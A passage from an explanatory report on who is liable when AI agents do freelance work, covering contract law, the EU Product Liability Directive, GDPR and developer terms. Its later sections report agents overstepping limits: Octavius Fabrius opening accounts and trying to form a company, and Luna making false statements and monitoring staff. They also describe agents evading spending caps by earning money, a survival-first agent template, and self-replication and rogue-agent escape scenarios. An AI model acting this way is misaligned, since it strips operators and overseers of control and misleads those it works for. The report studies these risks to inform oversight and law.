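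Contracts often reduce the claim further. A clause that caps the seller's liability at the fee would cut the $6,500 to $400, though courts in some countries refuse to enforce unreasonable caps. Large firms protect themselves too. Deloitte gave "no warranty of completeness" in its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), which it delivered before the final report, and its letters carry a notice that an Australian professional standards scheme limits its liability.

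Even without a cap, a freelance client often gets back no more than the fee, because Upwork's dispute process covers only the money in escrow. Suing for the other $6,100 could easily cost more than that in lawyers' fees, especially if the operator lives in another country.

Moffatt recovered a small loss because the claim was cheap to bring and Air Canada was easy to find and able to pay. The tribunal charged C$125, which it made the airline repay, and the parties exchanged written submissions. By comparison, each side in an Upwork arbitration normally pays $337.50 and may not get it back.

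Claims by injured customers and claims against the AI's developer follow different rules.

### Whether an agent's click binds its operator

A client can claim for breach of contract only if it has a contract with the operator. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, deals with much of this problem. It covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about it or read its terms.

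That doesn't settle whose contract it is. The client can tie the act to a particular person with any relevant evidence, such as the account or security key the agent used. The drafters treated programs as tools and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. They also foresaw that AI might one day act on its own initiative and left it to the courts to adapt.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law for judges and lawyers, reaches a similar result. Its commentary treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected.

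Some scholars think agency law is useful for AI anyway. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, when it must ask for permission and whether it may hand tasks to others. Lawyers have long dealt with the same questions about human agents, under headings such as authority, loyalty and delegation.

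Kolt doesn't think the usual ways of managing human agents will be enough for AI agents. A firm can motivate a salesman with commission, watch what he does and sue him if he cheats. An AI agent may not respond to incentives, its decisions may be hard to interpret, and it may act too fast and too often for anyone to supervise. Kolt therefore uses agency law mainly to identify the problems and argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to deal with them.

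*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap". Protocols such as MCP can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or what authority that person gave it. A log might show that an agent used its operator's key to send a bid, but not whether the operator had told it to bid on that kind of work.

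### A job the operator never wanted

Suppose a translator tells her agent to look for jobs translating manuals of up to 2,000 words. Overnight, the agent offers to translate 90,000 words of hospital equipment manuals for $8,000 by Friday, and the client accepts. On a market where a winning bid is enough to form a contract, she has one by the time she wakes up. Upwork's official connection would have required her to accept the job on the website herself.

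If the agent is a tool, the contract almost certainly binds her. She authorized the software to bid, and the client saw an ordinary offer from a translator. Her private instructions don't matter because the client couldn't read them.

Agency law would normally produce the same result for a different reason. Although the agent lacked actual authority, which depends on what she told it to do, it would have had apparent authority because of what her own conduct led the client to believe. She set up an account that advertises translation and let the agent bid through it, so a reasonable client would assume the bid was genuine.

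The two approaches differ when a job has nothing to do with the account. If the translator's agent offers to design a bridge, a client can't reasonably assume that she authorized it, so under agency law the client may have no contract with her. A human agent who exceeded their authority would generally have to compensate the client. Software can't pay, so the client would get nothing, which is a good reason to doubt that agency law fits. If courts made the operator pay anyway, the comparison with human agents would add little to the rule about tools.

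She can't defend a contract claim by arguing that she couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do, and that argument is becoming weaker in negligence as well. Blycha and colleagues point out that deployed agents have publicly exceeded their instructions before. The law generally requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not exactly how it would happen, so they argue that an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk its operator accepts.

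Her best move is to tell the client immediately. If she lets the agent start work or takes the money, she confirms the contract. If she backs out and the client has to pay another translator $9,000, she may owe the $1,000 difference. That loss is manageable for one job, but if the agent won 30 such jobs in a night, she could owe $30,000. Limits on job size and the number of open bids would have prevented most of that loss, if the software enforced them and the agent couldn't change them.

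She would have a better defense if the agent had bid $400 instead of $8,000. A $400 bid is less than half a cent per word, and courts often release a party from a mistaken offer if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake.

The outcome is less clear when the client uses an agent too. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. The court asked what the winning side's programmer had known when he wrote the software. It found that he hadn't known the other side would be making a mistake, so the exchange had been wrong to cancel the trades. Those programs followed fixed rules, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop further for AI.

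If a court applied that reasoning to the hospital manuals, it would ask what the client's staff knew when they set up their agent. They probably knew nothing about a bid that arrived at three in the morning, so the translator might have to honor a price that nobody on either side had seen. An American court could still refuse to enforce such a lopsided bargain, but the translator would have to go to court to find out.

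## Harmful work: the EU Product Liability Directive and the limits of claims against developers

The customer who burned an arm because of the mistranslated heater manual has no contract with the translator or the developer of the translator's AI agent. Product liability does not require a contract or proof of carelessness, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends it to software.

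The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market on or after December 9, 2026. The original text covered only products released after that date, but a correction moved the start a day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's progress report. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 law. That law therefore covers an AI model released in November 2026 unless its developer later changes it substantially, but the new rules cover a program that the model writes for a client on December 10.

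### Software is a product, but information isn't

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and that includes AI systems.

The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it doesn't cover much of what freelancers sell, including articles, legal summaries and translations. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view of the old law in 2021, when it held that a newspaper column wasn't a defective product. The column, in an Austrian newspaper, had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction.

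The burned customer can still claim against the heater company, because a court judges a heater together with its instructions. A claim against the translator would probably require proof that she was careless, because she supplied only text. A lawyer might argue that the manual is a component of the heater, since components can be intangible, but that would make the exclusion for information easy to avoid.

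Some files count as products because machines act on them directly. If an agent designs a bracket for 3D printing, and the printed bracket snaps and injures someone, the operator who sold the file can be liable. GPT-5.5's picture of a bathroom would not be one of these files, because no machine builds anything from it.

An operator who sells programs seems to have a weak case for arguing that she supplied a service, or only source code, both of which the directive excludes. Source code that somebody merely reads is information, but a working program can do damage when it runs, and anyone who develops software counts as its manufacturer.

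### The operator as manufacturer

Someone who has a product designed or made, or who puts their own name on it, can also count as its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, though not for lost money. Using AI at work doesn't make anyone a manufacturer. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT and remains liable for mistakes in them under the ordinary rules.

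When an agent writes a web shop, the operator is the manufacturer of the shop and the developer is the manufacturer of the agent. The developer may also be liable for a defective shop as a component manufacturer, but only if its product is part of the shop. A customer-service chatbot that runs on the developer's model is such a part. A model that wrote the code and then stopped running probably isn't, so an injured person would have to show that the agent itself was defective and that the defect led to the harm.

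It is unclear how courts will treat that claim. The agent is a product, but the complaint would be about what it wrote, and the directive doesn't cover information. But the directive's introduction states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm the behavior causes. A court could reasonably treat an agent that deletes a user's files as defective, but it would have more difficulty doing so with an agent that wrote 10 centimetres instead of 100.

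The exemption for open-source software protects volunteers. If the agent builds the shop around a free login program with a security hole, the program's developers are not liable, but an operator who puts it in a paid product is liable for it. The exemption ends when someone supplies the program commercially, for example in return for payment or for personal data that isn't used solely to improve security or compatibility. It is less certain whether the exemption applies when an AI company gives away a model to attract customers for its other services. Januschewsky, who works in communications and is about to test a first app with outside users, doubts that even a free tool on a company's website would qualify, but is unsure.

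### What makes software defective and who has to prove it

Software is defective if it lacks the safety the public can expect or the law requires. A web shop that loses sales because of a confusing checkout is bad work, but it isn't defective in this sense. A court considers the program's foreseeable use and misuse, whether it meets cybersecurity requirements, and how its ability to learn affects safety. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't make an unsafe program safe. The release of a better model also doesn't prove that the previous one was defective.

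After delivery, a manufacturer that still controls the software is liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply security updates. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers always has this control. An operator who charges a monthly fee to maintain the shop also has it, but one who hands over the code and loses access to the shop probably doesn't.

Suppose the heater company pays an operator $600 for a phone app that controls its heaters. The agent's code ignores the temperature limit, and a heater starts a fire that burns a tenant. The tenant has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which would be hard if it meant finding the faulty line of code. The directive helps by giving the tenant access to evidence and letting courts presume what the tenant can't prove.

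Once the tenant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the operator or the heater company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's instructions and any test results. It can require them to compile records into a form that a non-specialist can understand, but it must limit the request to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. An operator who never kept logs may have little to disclose, and the missing logs count as a safety failure only if the law required the product to record them.

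A court also presumes a defect if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the app was defective and the fire is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the fire. In a technically complex case, the tenant may need to show only that the app was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the fire, without explaining how the AI works. The defendant can rebut each presumption with evidence.

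If the tenant wins, both the heater company and the operator can be liable for the whole amount. The operator can't rely on a clause that caps her liability at $600, because neither a contract nor national law can limit liability to an injured person under the directive. The tenant generally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable, but the right to sue normally expires ten years after the app reached the market.

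If the operator is a small software business, it can ask the heater company to agree not to recover the compensation from it. This agreement would not stop the tenant from making a claim against the operator.

### When a marketplace is liable

A platform that only connects buyers and sellers is generally exempt. To make it liable as a distributor, an injured person has to get past several conditions:

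- The platform lets consumers buy from traders.
- It presents the product or arranges the sale so that an average consumer would think the platform, or a seller under its control, was supplying it.
- Nobody can identify a manufacturer, importer or similar party in the EU.
- The injured person asks the platform to name one, and it fails to do so within a month.

Upwork would rarely meet these conditions because its clients are mostly businesses and each profile shows who the seller is. An agent marketplace that sells to consumers, displays its own brand and hides the agent's operator comes closer to meeting them. If the operator lives outside the EU, telling the injured person the operator's name may not be enough, because the platform is supposed to identify someone established in the EU.

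### Late laws in many member states

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states were supposed to have in place by December 9. Reed Smith found in August 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since passed its law and published it on October 27. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes it as the first full revision of German product liability law since 1989. Januschewsky reports that Austria had only a ministry draft on December 4. At least four countries therefore had their laws ready by then, and probably more, because the Dutch and Slovak bills were already in parliament in August.

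If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, an injured person usually can't rely on the directive itself to sue a company. The old national law still applies, though judges have to interpret it in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. For a person harmed by faulty software in Austria, the old argument about whether software is a product could therefore continue for a while.

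National versions of the directive will also differ. In a later update, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) compares the drafts. Most keep a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's does not. An AI developer would have trouble using that defense if its own tests had shown the type of error in question. Finland and Sweden also proposed a lower threshold for helping claimants who struggle to prove a complex case, and Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits that.

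### The losses it doesn't cover

Only a natural person can claim under the directive, so the heater company can't use it. The harm must be death, personal injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Personal injury includes psychological harm if a medical professional has recognized it. The directive removes the old €500 deductible for property damage.

The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for work or to the defective product itself. When an agent's program ruins a designer's laptop, she can claim for it if she also used it privately. She can't claim for the client files on it, because the directive excludes data that has any professional use. Pure economic loss or a breach of privacy isn't enough for a claim on its own.

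These exclusions cover most of what goes wrong in freelance work. The $6,500 the heater company pays for a new translation and another print run is pure economic loss, as are the sales it loses while waiting for the manuals. The directive protects people from dangerous products, so businesses have to rely on contracts to protect themselves against losses like these.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped with a wider range of claims. It was meant for cases where the claimant has to prove fault, such as negligence. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Companies could have used it too, and it would have covered any loss that national law already compensates. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify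 EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

No single law has replaced the proposed AI Liability Directive, which was withdrawn. Contract law, national negligence rules and data protection law each cover part of the gap. The directive wouldn't have filled all of it either, because claimants would still have had to prove fault, and German negligence law, for example, doesn't normally compensate pure economic loss.

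Incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems revived the argument over liability in the autumn of 2026. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, who said several members of the European Parliament saw gaps in the law that left people and European businesses exposed. Stanciuc reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in October, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Fines under the AI Act, however, don't go to whoever suffered the loss. In the Dutch parliament, *Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid* (Dassen, 2026) raised the issue of a legal framework for damage caused by AI models.

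### A $600 web shop that leaks customer records

This example and its figures are invented, except for the fees and caps, which come from real contract terms. A small company in Hamburg that sells teapots hires an operator through Upwork to build a web shop for $600, and the operator's AI agent writes all the code. The shop looks good and takes payments correctly, so the company approves it.

The agent forgot one check. Each order has its own page, and the shop doesn't test whether the person opening the page placed that order. Anyone who changes the order number in the web address can read another customer's name, address and purchases. Four months later, someone copies the records of all 2,000 customers and posts them online. The company's losses come to $50,000:

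- $15,000 to investigate the leak and repair the shop
- $5,000 for legal advice and notices to customers
- $20,000 in lost sales while the shop is closed
- $10,000 in compensation, for 100 customers who claim $100 each

| Claim | Legal basis | Main obstacle | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company against operator | Breach of contract | Finding an operator who can pay | $50,000 in law, often far less in practice |
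| Company against Upwork | Upwork's terms | Exclusion of liability | About $120, possibly nothing |
| Company against AI developer | Negligence | No contract, and the loss is purely economic | Probably nothing |
| Customers against company | EU data protection law | Proving harm | Perhaps €100 each without further harm |

The company's strongest legal claim of the three is against the operator. A competent programmer checks who can open an order page, and anyone who builds a web shop can foresee that a leak will cost the owner money. The contract may cap the operator's liability, but a judge might not enforce the cap if it is in standard terms. The main difficulty is collecting the money, because the loss is more than 83 times her fee. If she has $3,000 in savings and no insurance, a $50,000 judgment would bring the company about $3,000, minus the cost of getting it.

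If this is the company's only recent job on Upwork, the platform's general liability cap limits the claim to the fees for that job, which are at most $120 from both sides combined. The directive doesn't help the company claim against Upwork or the developer, because the company isn't a natural person and lost only money.

That leaves negligence as the only realistic claim against the developer. The company would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care to a business it had never dealt with, and overcome the usual restrictions on recovering pure economic loss. Even then, the developer could argue that it supplied a general-purpose tool and that the operator chose to use it for a shop without testing the result. Evidence that the developer knew its agent regularly skipped this check would strengthen the company's case, but might not be enough.

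The customers have a stronger claim against the company than the company has against anyone except the operator. The company decides why and how the shop uses personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes it responsible for keeping that data secure. It can avoid paying compensation only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the damage. That would be hard if it never arranged a security test, and it can't simply blame the agent.

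Customers must prove they suffered harm. In a 2024 case about records copied from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that losing control of personal data could be enough, and suggested that around €100 might be appropriate compensation. A customer who lost money to fraud could claim more if they could trace it to the leak. If all 2,000 customers claimed $100 each, the company would owe $200,000 instead of $10,000.

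The customers could claim against the operator under the GDPR if she also hosted the shop and handled the data for the company, but probably not if she only wrote the code and handed it over. The new directive doesn't cover the leak itself, though a customer who developed a medically recognized illness because of the leak might try to claim under it.

### What developers' terms leave to the operator

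An operator who has to pay for the leak might want the developer to share the cost. Unlike the teapot company, she has a contract with the developer.

In 2025, OpenAI's terms for individual users outside Europe made users responsible for their content and for checking the output's accuracy, with human review where appropriate. The company limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. An operator with a $20 monthly subscription could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI, even if she proved that the agent was at fault. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms of that period also generally capped liability at a year's fees.

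Both companies promised to defend business customers against certain intellectual property claims. That helps an operator whose agent reproduces someone else's code, but not one whose agent leaves customer records unsecured. OpenAI's terms for individual users also required a business that used the service to cover OpenAI's losses from other people's claims over that use.

Banks can divide the risk in a similar way. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent.

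An indemnity could also weaken the new European rules in practice. A developer can't use its terms to avoid paying someone injured by a defective agent, but after paying, it could try to recover the money from the operator under the indemnity. That might fail, because some countries restrict unfair terms between businesses. If it succeeded, the operator would bear a cost that the directive had placed on the developer, and the injured person would be no worse off.

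### The position in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law and has traditionally covered physical things. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, but suggested that software might be different if it failed to work as designed.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot app for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later settled, so there was no final ruling. The judge's decision could help someone injured by an agent's faulty software, but it would be less useful to a client who received a wrong translation, because that complaint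 would still be mainly about words.

The teapot company would have the same problem in the United States as in Germany. Most states apply an economic loss rule, which generally prevents a buyer from using product liability to recover money lost because a product didn't work. The buyer is supposed to rely on its contract instead, and here the contract is with the operator.

Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would change developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm from them. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their systems, if the developers publish technical information about those systems.

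In the autumn of 2026, senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They wanted it to cover users as well as makers, so an operator could be liable too. However, their main concern was cyberattacks by rogue agents, which is a different problem from an agent building a web shop that leaks data.

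### Should the developer pay?

The main argument for making developers pay is that they can fix a fault once for everyone. If an agent often fails to check who is opening an order page, its developer can train it to do so, which saves thousands of operators from each having to find the same mistake. The developer also sees far more failures than any operator and can spread the cost over all its customers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovative (quoted in Stanciuc).

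The reply is that operators choose the task and decide how to check the work. The developer doesn't know whether a page of code will end up in a hobby project or a pharmacy's patient database. The teapot operator knew the shop would hold customer records, charged $600 for the job and could have tested the order page in a few minutes. If the developer had to cover every loss, the operator would have less reason to test, and the developer would probably raise prices or refuse risky jobs, even for operators who check carefully.

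Both arguments are right about part of the problem, as some more invented numbers show. Suppose that one in 500 web shops built by an agent has a leak that costs $50,000. The expected loss is $100 per shop:

$50,000 ÷ 500 = $100

If better training halves the number of leaks, it saves $50 per shop, or $500,000 across 10,000 shops. No single operator has a reason to pay for that training or a way to carry it out. Suppose an operator can spend $30 on a test that catches 80% of the remaining leaks. The test saves another $40 per shop, so it is still worth running after the developer has improved the agent.

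Keeping total costs lowest therefore requires effort from both the developer and the operator, and a rule that puts the whole loss on one of them discourages the other from making that effort. A fairer rule would make the developer share the loss when its agent makes a common mistake that the developer knew about and could have fixed. The operator would pay when she used the agent for an unsuitable job or skipped a check that any competent programmer would make. In the web shop case, both conditions might apply, and the court would have to divide the $50,000 loss between them.

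Courts would then need to know how often the agent made that mistake and what the developer had done about it, which an outsider can't easily find out. The new directive's evidence rules could help, but only for the injuries and damage it covers. Shared liability also wouldn't guarantee payment if the operator had no money or insurance. For now, the developer's main reason to fix the fault that affected the teapot shop is commercial, since operators who keep having to repair leaks may switch to another agent.

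## Octavius Fabrius: an agent that looked for work unprompted, and what earning means for oversight

An operator normally chooses the work an agent does, which is a large part of the case for holding the operator liable when that work goes wrong. In early 2026, an agent called Octavius Fabrius applied for hundreds of jobs that its operator, Dan Botero, had never told it to seek. Axios reported this that March in *Meet Octavius Fabrius, the AI agent who applied for 278 jobs*, relying mostly on Botero's account. Botero is head of engineering at Anon, which works on authentication for agents, so he knows the subject well but also has a commercial interest in it.

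### What Botero asked for and what the agent did

Botero built the agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to try out OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects an AI model to messaging apps, files and online accounts. By default, OpenClaw has the agent read a checklist every 30 minutes and decide whether anything needs doing, even if the user hasn't typed anything, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*. An agent can therefore keep working on an unfinished goal overnight.

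Botero suggested that the agent try to get a government job. The agent needed a web domain for that, so he gave it a virtual payment card with a limited budget and asked it to pay him back. It then began looking for any kind of job. In one week it applied for 278 jobs on LinkedIn and Craigslist, and to two start-up accelerators and two hackathons.

| Step | Who started it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
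| Look for a government job | Botero | The agent needed money for a domain |
| Repay the advance | Botero | The agent began looking for paid work |
| Apply for jobs of any kind | The agent | A supplement company gave it a trial |
| Open Hotmail, LinkedIn and GitHub accounts | The agent | LinkedIn later took the profile down |
| Form a company | The agent | Botero refused to give his Social Security number |

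The agent's search for work was only partly unprompted. Botero had already raised the idea of a job, and asking an agent to repay a debt gives it a reason to earn money. The agent's methods went furthest beyond his request. He hadn't asked for new accounts or a company, and he told Axios he was "pretty sure" the accounts broke the sites' terms.

He also trained the agent as it worked. The show notes for his interview on AI-Curious' *The Wild Story of “Octavius Fabrius,” the World’s First AI Agent* (2026) mention coaching it "like a manager" and a feedback loop that kept it focused on jobs, so some of its persistence may have come from him.

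The agent didn't pose as a person. Its LinkedIn profile read "I'm not a human pretending to be good with AI—I am AI", and it wrote on Substack about how hard it was to find work. An employer who received its application through Craigslist may never have seen either page.

The supplement company, which sells products for menopause, gave the agent a trial copywriting assignment. The hiring manager rejected the work because it "was too AI obvious unfortunately". Perhaps the manager had missed the disclosure, or the company was happy to hire an AI as long as customers couldn't tell. The company probably lost little more than the time it took to read the copy. If the company had published a false health claim from the copy, Botero would have been the obvious person to pursue, even though he hadn't picked the job.

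The request for his Social Security number could have changed that. A company can hold a bank account and sign contracts in its own name, and its owner usually isn't liable for its debts. A client with a complaint might then have had a claim only against a company that owned a web domain and a few dollars.

The agent eventually found "a real paid role", according to AI-Curious. The show notes link to the sign-up page for a service called ChartGEX, with the agent's name as a referral code, so its pay may depend on how many customers it brings in.

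### Earning money and being able to spend it

A spending limit is one of the simplest controls an operator has. If she gives an agent a card with a $50 monthly limit, it can't spend more than $50 of her money each month. But if the agent earns $400 for translating the heater manual and keeps the money in a wallet it controls, it has eight months' worth of its budget to spend, and the card does little to limit its spending. It could rent more computing power, subscribe to better tools or pay people to do things it can't do itself.

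Anthropic's *Project Vend*, about letting a model run a small shop, draws the same connection. It calls an AI that could improve itself and earn money without human intervention "a striking new actor in economic and political life". It adds that more autonomous AIs may in the longer term have reason to acquire resources without human oversight.

An agent's income puts oversight at risk when the agent can both receive the money and spend it, as it can on agent marketplaces that pay into a crypto wallet if it holds the key. If the money instead goes to the operator's bank account and she approves each purchase, an agent that does $10,000 of work a month is no harder to control than one that does none.

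Where the limit is set also matters. Edvisage Global's *I Registered My AI Agent on a Freelance Marketplace* describes an operator who wrote a limit of $1 a day into the scripts that made an agent bid and deliver work. The limit is sensible, but an agent with permission to edit those scripts could raise it. The agent couldn't raise a card limit that the card company enforces.

Some developers want agents to depend on their own earnings. Automaton, an open-source template from a project called Conway, checks the agent's wallet regularly, cuts spending when the balance runs low and stops the agent when it reaches zero. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, says Automaton is designed to put survival ahead of completing tasks. This is bad for clients, because an agent that needs a payment to keep running has more reason to submit a fake render that the client might approve.

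An agent may also spend resources on things nobody asked for. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money describes a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which agents gave up on their own tasks to put their resources into shared research projects.

### Where somebody can still stop it

An agent that works for money needs an account to find clients, a way to get paid and computers to run on. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay on agents that copy themselves, covers payment and computing in its discussion of how a runaway agent could be shut down. Under computing, it distinguishes the company that hosts the agent's program from the company that supplies the model. The Fabrius case tested some of these dependencies better than others.

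| Stopping point | Who can act | Tested in the Fabrius case? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | LinkedIn, GitHub, a freelance platform | Yes, LinkedIn removed the profile |
| Payout | A bank, card company or client | Partly, the agent couldn't form its company |
| Computing | The host or the model's developer | No sign that anyone tried |

LinkedIn seems to have acted late, because the profile was still up when Axios described the 278 applications. 404 Media reported that LinkedIn has also removed at least two accounts for AI "co-workers" that were listed as open to work. These agents were easy to find because their profiles identified them as AI. Removing a profile also doesn't stop an agent from looking for work elsewhere, and Fabrius could still use email and Craigslist.

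The company was not formed because Botero refused to provide the Social Security number. No bank or state office had to decide whether to deal with an agent. Someone more curious or less careful might have entered the number, and the company would then have existed with a real person's details behind it.

Botero was always the person best placed to stop the agent, since he could switch it off. He chose to keep it running, and Axios reported that it was helping him with various tasks while he reined in its rogue behavior. The case doesn't show how hard it would be to stop an agent whose operator had lost interest or wanted it to continue.

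### Project Vend: an agent with a shop

The Fabrius case is a single account from the agent's operator. Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with the AI safety company Andon Labs, shows in more detail what an agent does with money.

In the first phase, in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. Its email tool couldn't send real messages, and Andon Labs restocked the shelves and secretly played the wholesaler. The customers and their payments were real.

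Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It gave discount codes to almost anyone who argued for one. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

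The second phase began with Claude Sonnet 4 and later used Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on that phase, says weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Better models helped, but so did letting Claudius see what it had paid for each item. One of the most useful changes was making it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The staff had also grown tired of haggling.

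Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds. It denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. In one message about targets, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a goal of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, when it was actually $12,350.80. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared too many of its weaknesses to be much of a check. Operators who have one agent review another's translation also face this problem.

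People still made the important decisions about money. Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no way to make payments, so it had to ask a human before every purchase. Humans also stepped in when it tried to do something it shouldn't. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee then told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

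By 2026, Andon Labs was letting AI agents hire people. It gave an agent called Luna a reported $100,000 and a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, according to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026). Luna posted job listings, interviewed people by phone and chose the staff, Blooloop reported. Another agent did the same to find a barista for an Andon Labs café, though the company built in protections for the workers, according to Fortune (2026).

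Luna's judgment was uneven. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) names one of its mistakes in the headline. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, says that Luna made false statements about the store, monitored employees and, because of system errors, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

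These shops show that an agent with money can get people to work for it, which is one of the steps from income to independence, but they don't show that it can earn the money. Andon Labs provided Luna's budget and signed the lease, so the landlord and the staff can go to the company if Luna stops paying.

### RepliBench: getting money and computing

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures that missing step more directly. It tests skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet without help. The tasks, run in controlled and simplified settings, include passing the identity checks that financial services use and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

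AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to get a copy running on another machine and keep it there.

A score of 60% does not mean that an AI could replicate itself six times out of ten. It would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If there were four steps, and each worked 60% of the time independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about 13% of the time:

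0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.13

The four steps are only an illustration. The real figure could be lower because the tasks are easier than their real versions, or higher if a model can retry after a failure. AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in the real world. It also noted that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model would try to copy itself.

For an operator with an agent on a freelance site, the uneven results matter more than the average. To exceed its budget, such an agent needs only to get money and find somewhere to spend it, not to steal anything or move to another machine. Those were the skills the models were best at. AISI doesn't seem to have published newer RepliBench scores, so there is no comparable figure for the models of late 2026.

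### How an agent could go on without an operator

In a scenario described by METR, as Longterm Wiki summarizes it, an AI agent gets out of human control, earns money, acquires computing power and uses it to run more copies of itself. If the copies were hidden in enough places, the authorities probably couldn't shut them all down. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching the scale of thousands or even millions of human workers.

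The income in METR's examples comes mostly from crime, such as email fraud against businesses. An agent that steals doesn't need good reviews or satisfied clients, so better checks on freelance sites wouldn't remove the danger. Honest income would help a runaway agent avoid notice, because clients who receive good translations don't complain the way fraud victims do. *Personality Self-Replicators* similarly argues that an agent that does no visible harm looks to its host like any other web program that calls an AI model.

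The essay also describes an easier version of the problem. An OpenClaw agent's identity fits in a few text files of about 50 kilobytes, while the model it uses stays on a developer's servers, so copying the agent is much easier than stealing a model. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which are costly but don't threaten civilization. In the discussion below the essay, its writer put the chance of serious harm from this in 2026 at under 20%, not counting scams that people start.

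METR didn't treat the danger as its most urgent concern either. According to PulseAugur's AI-written summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR gave lower priority to a separate test threshold for this danger than to measuring autonomy in general.

### Why it may stay remote, and what 2026 changed

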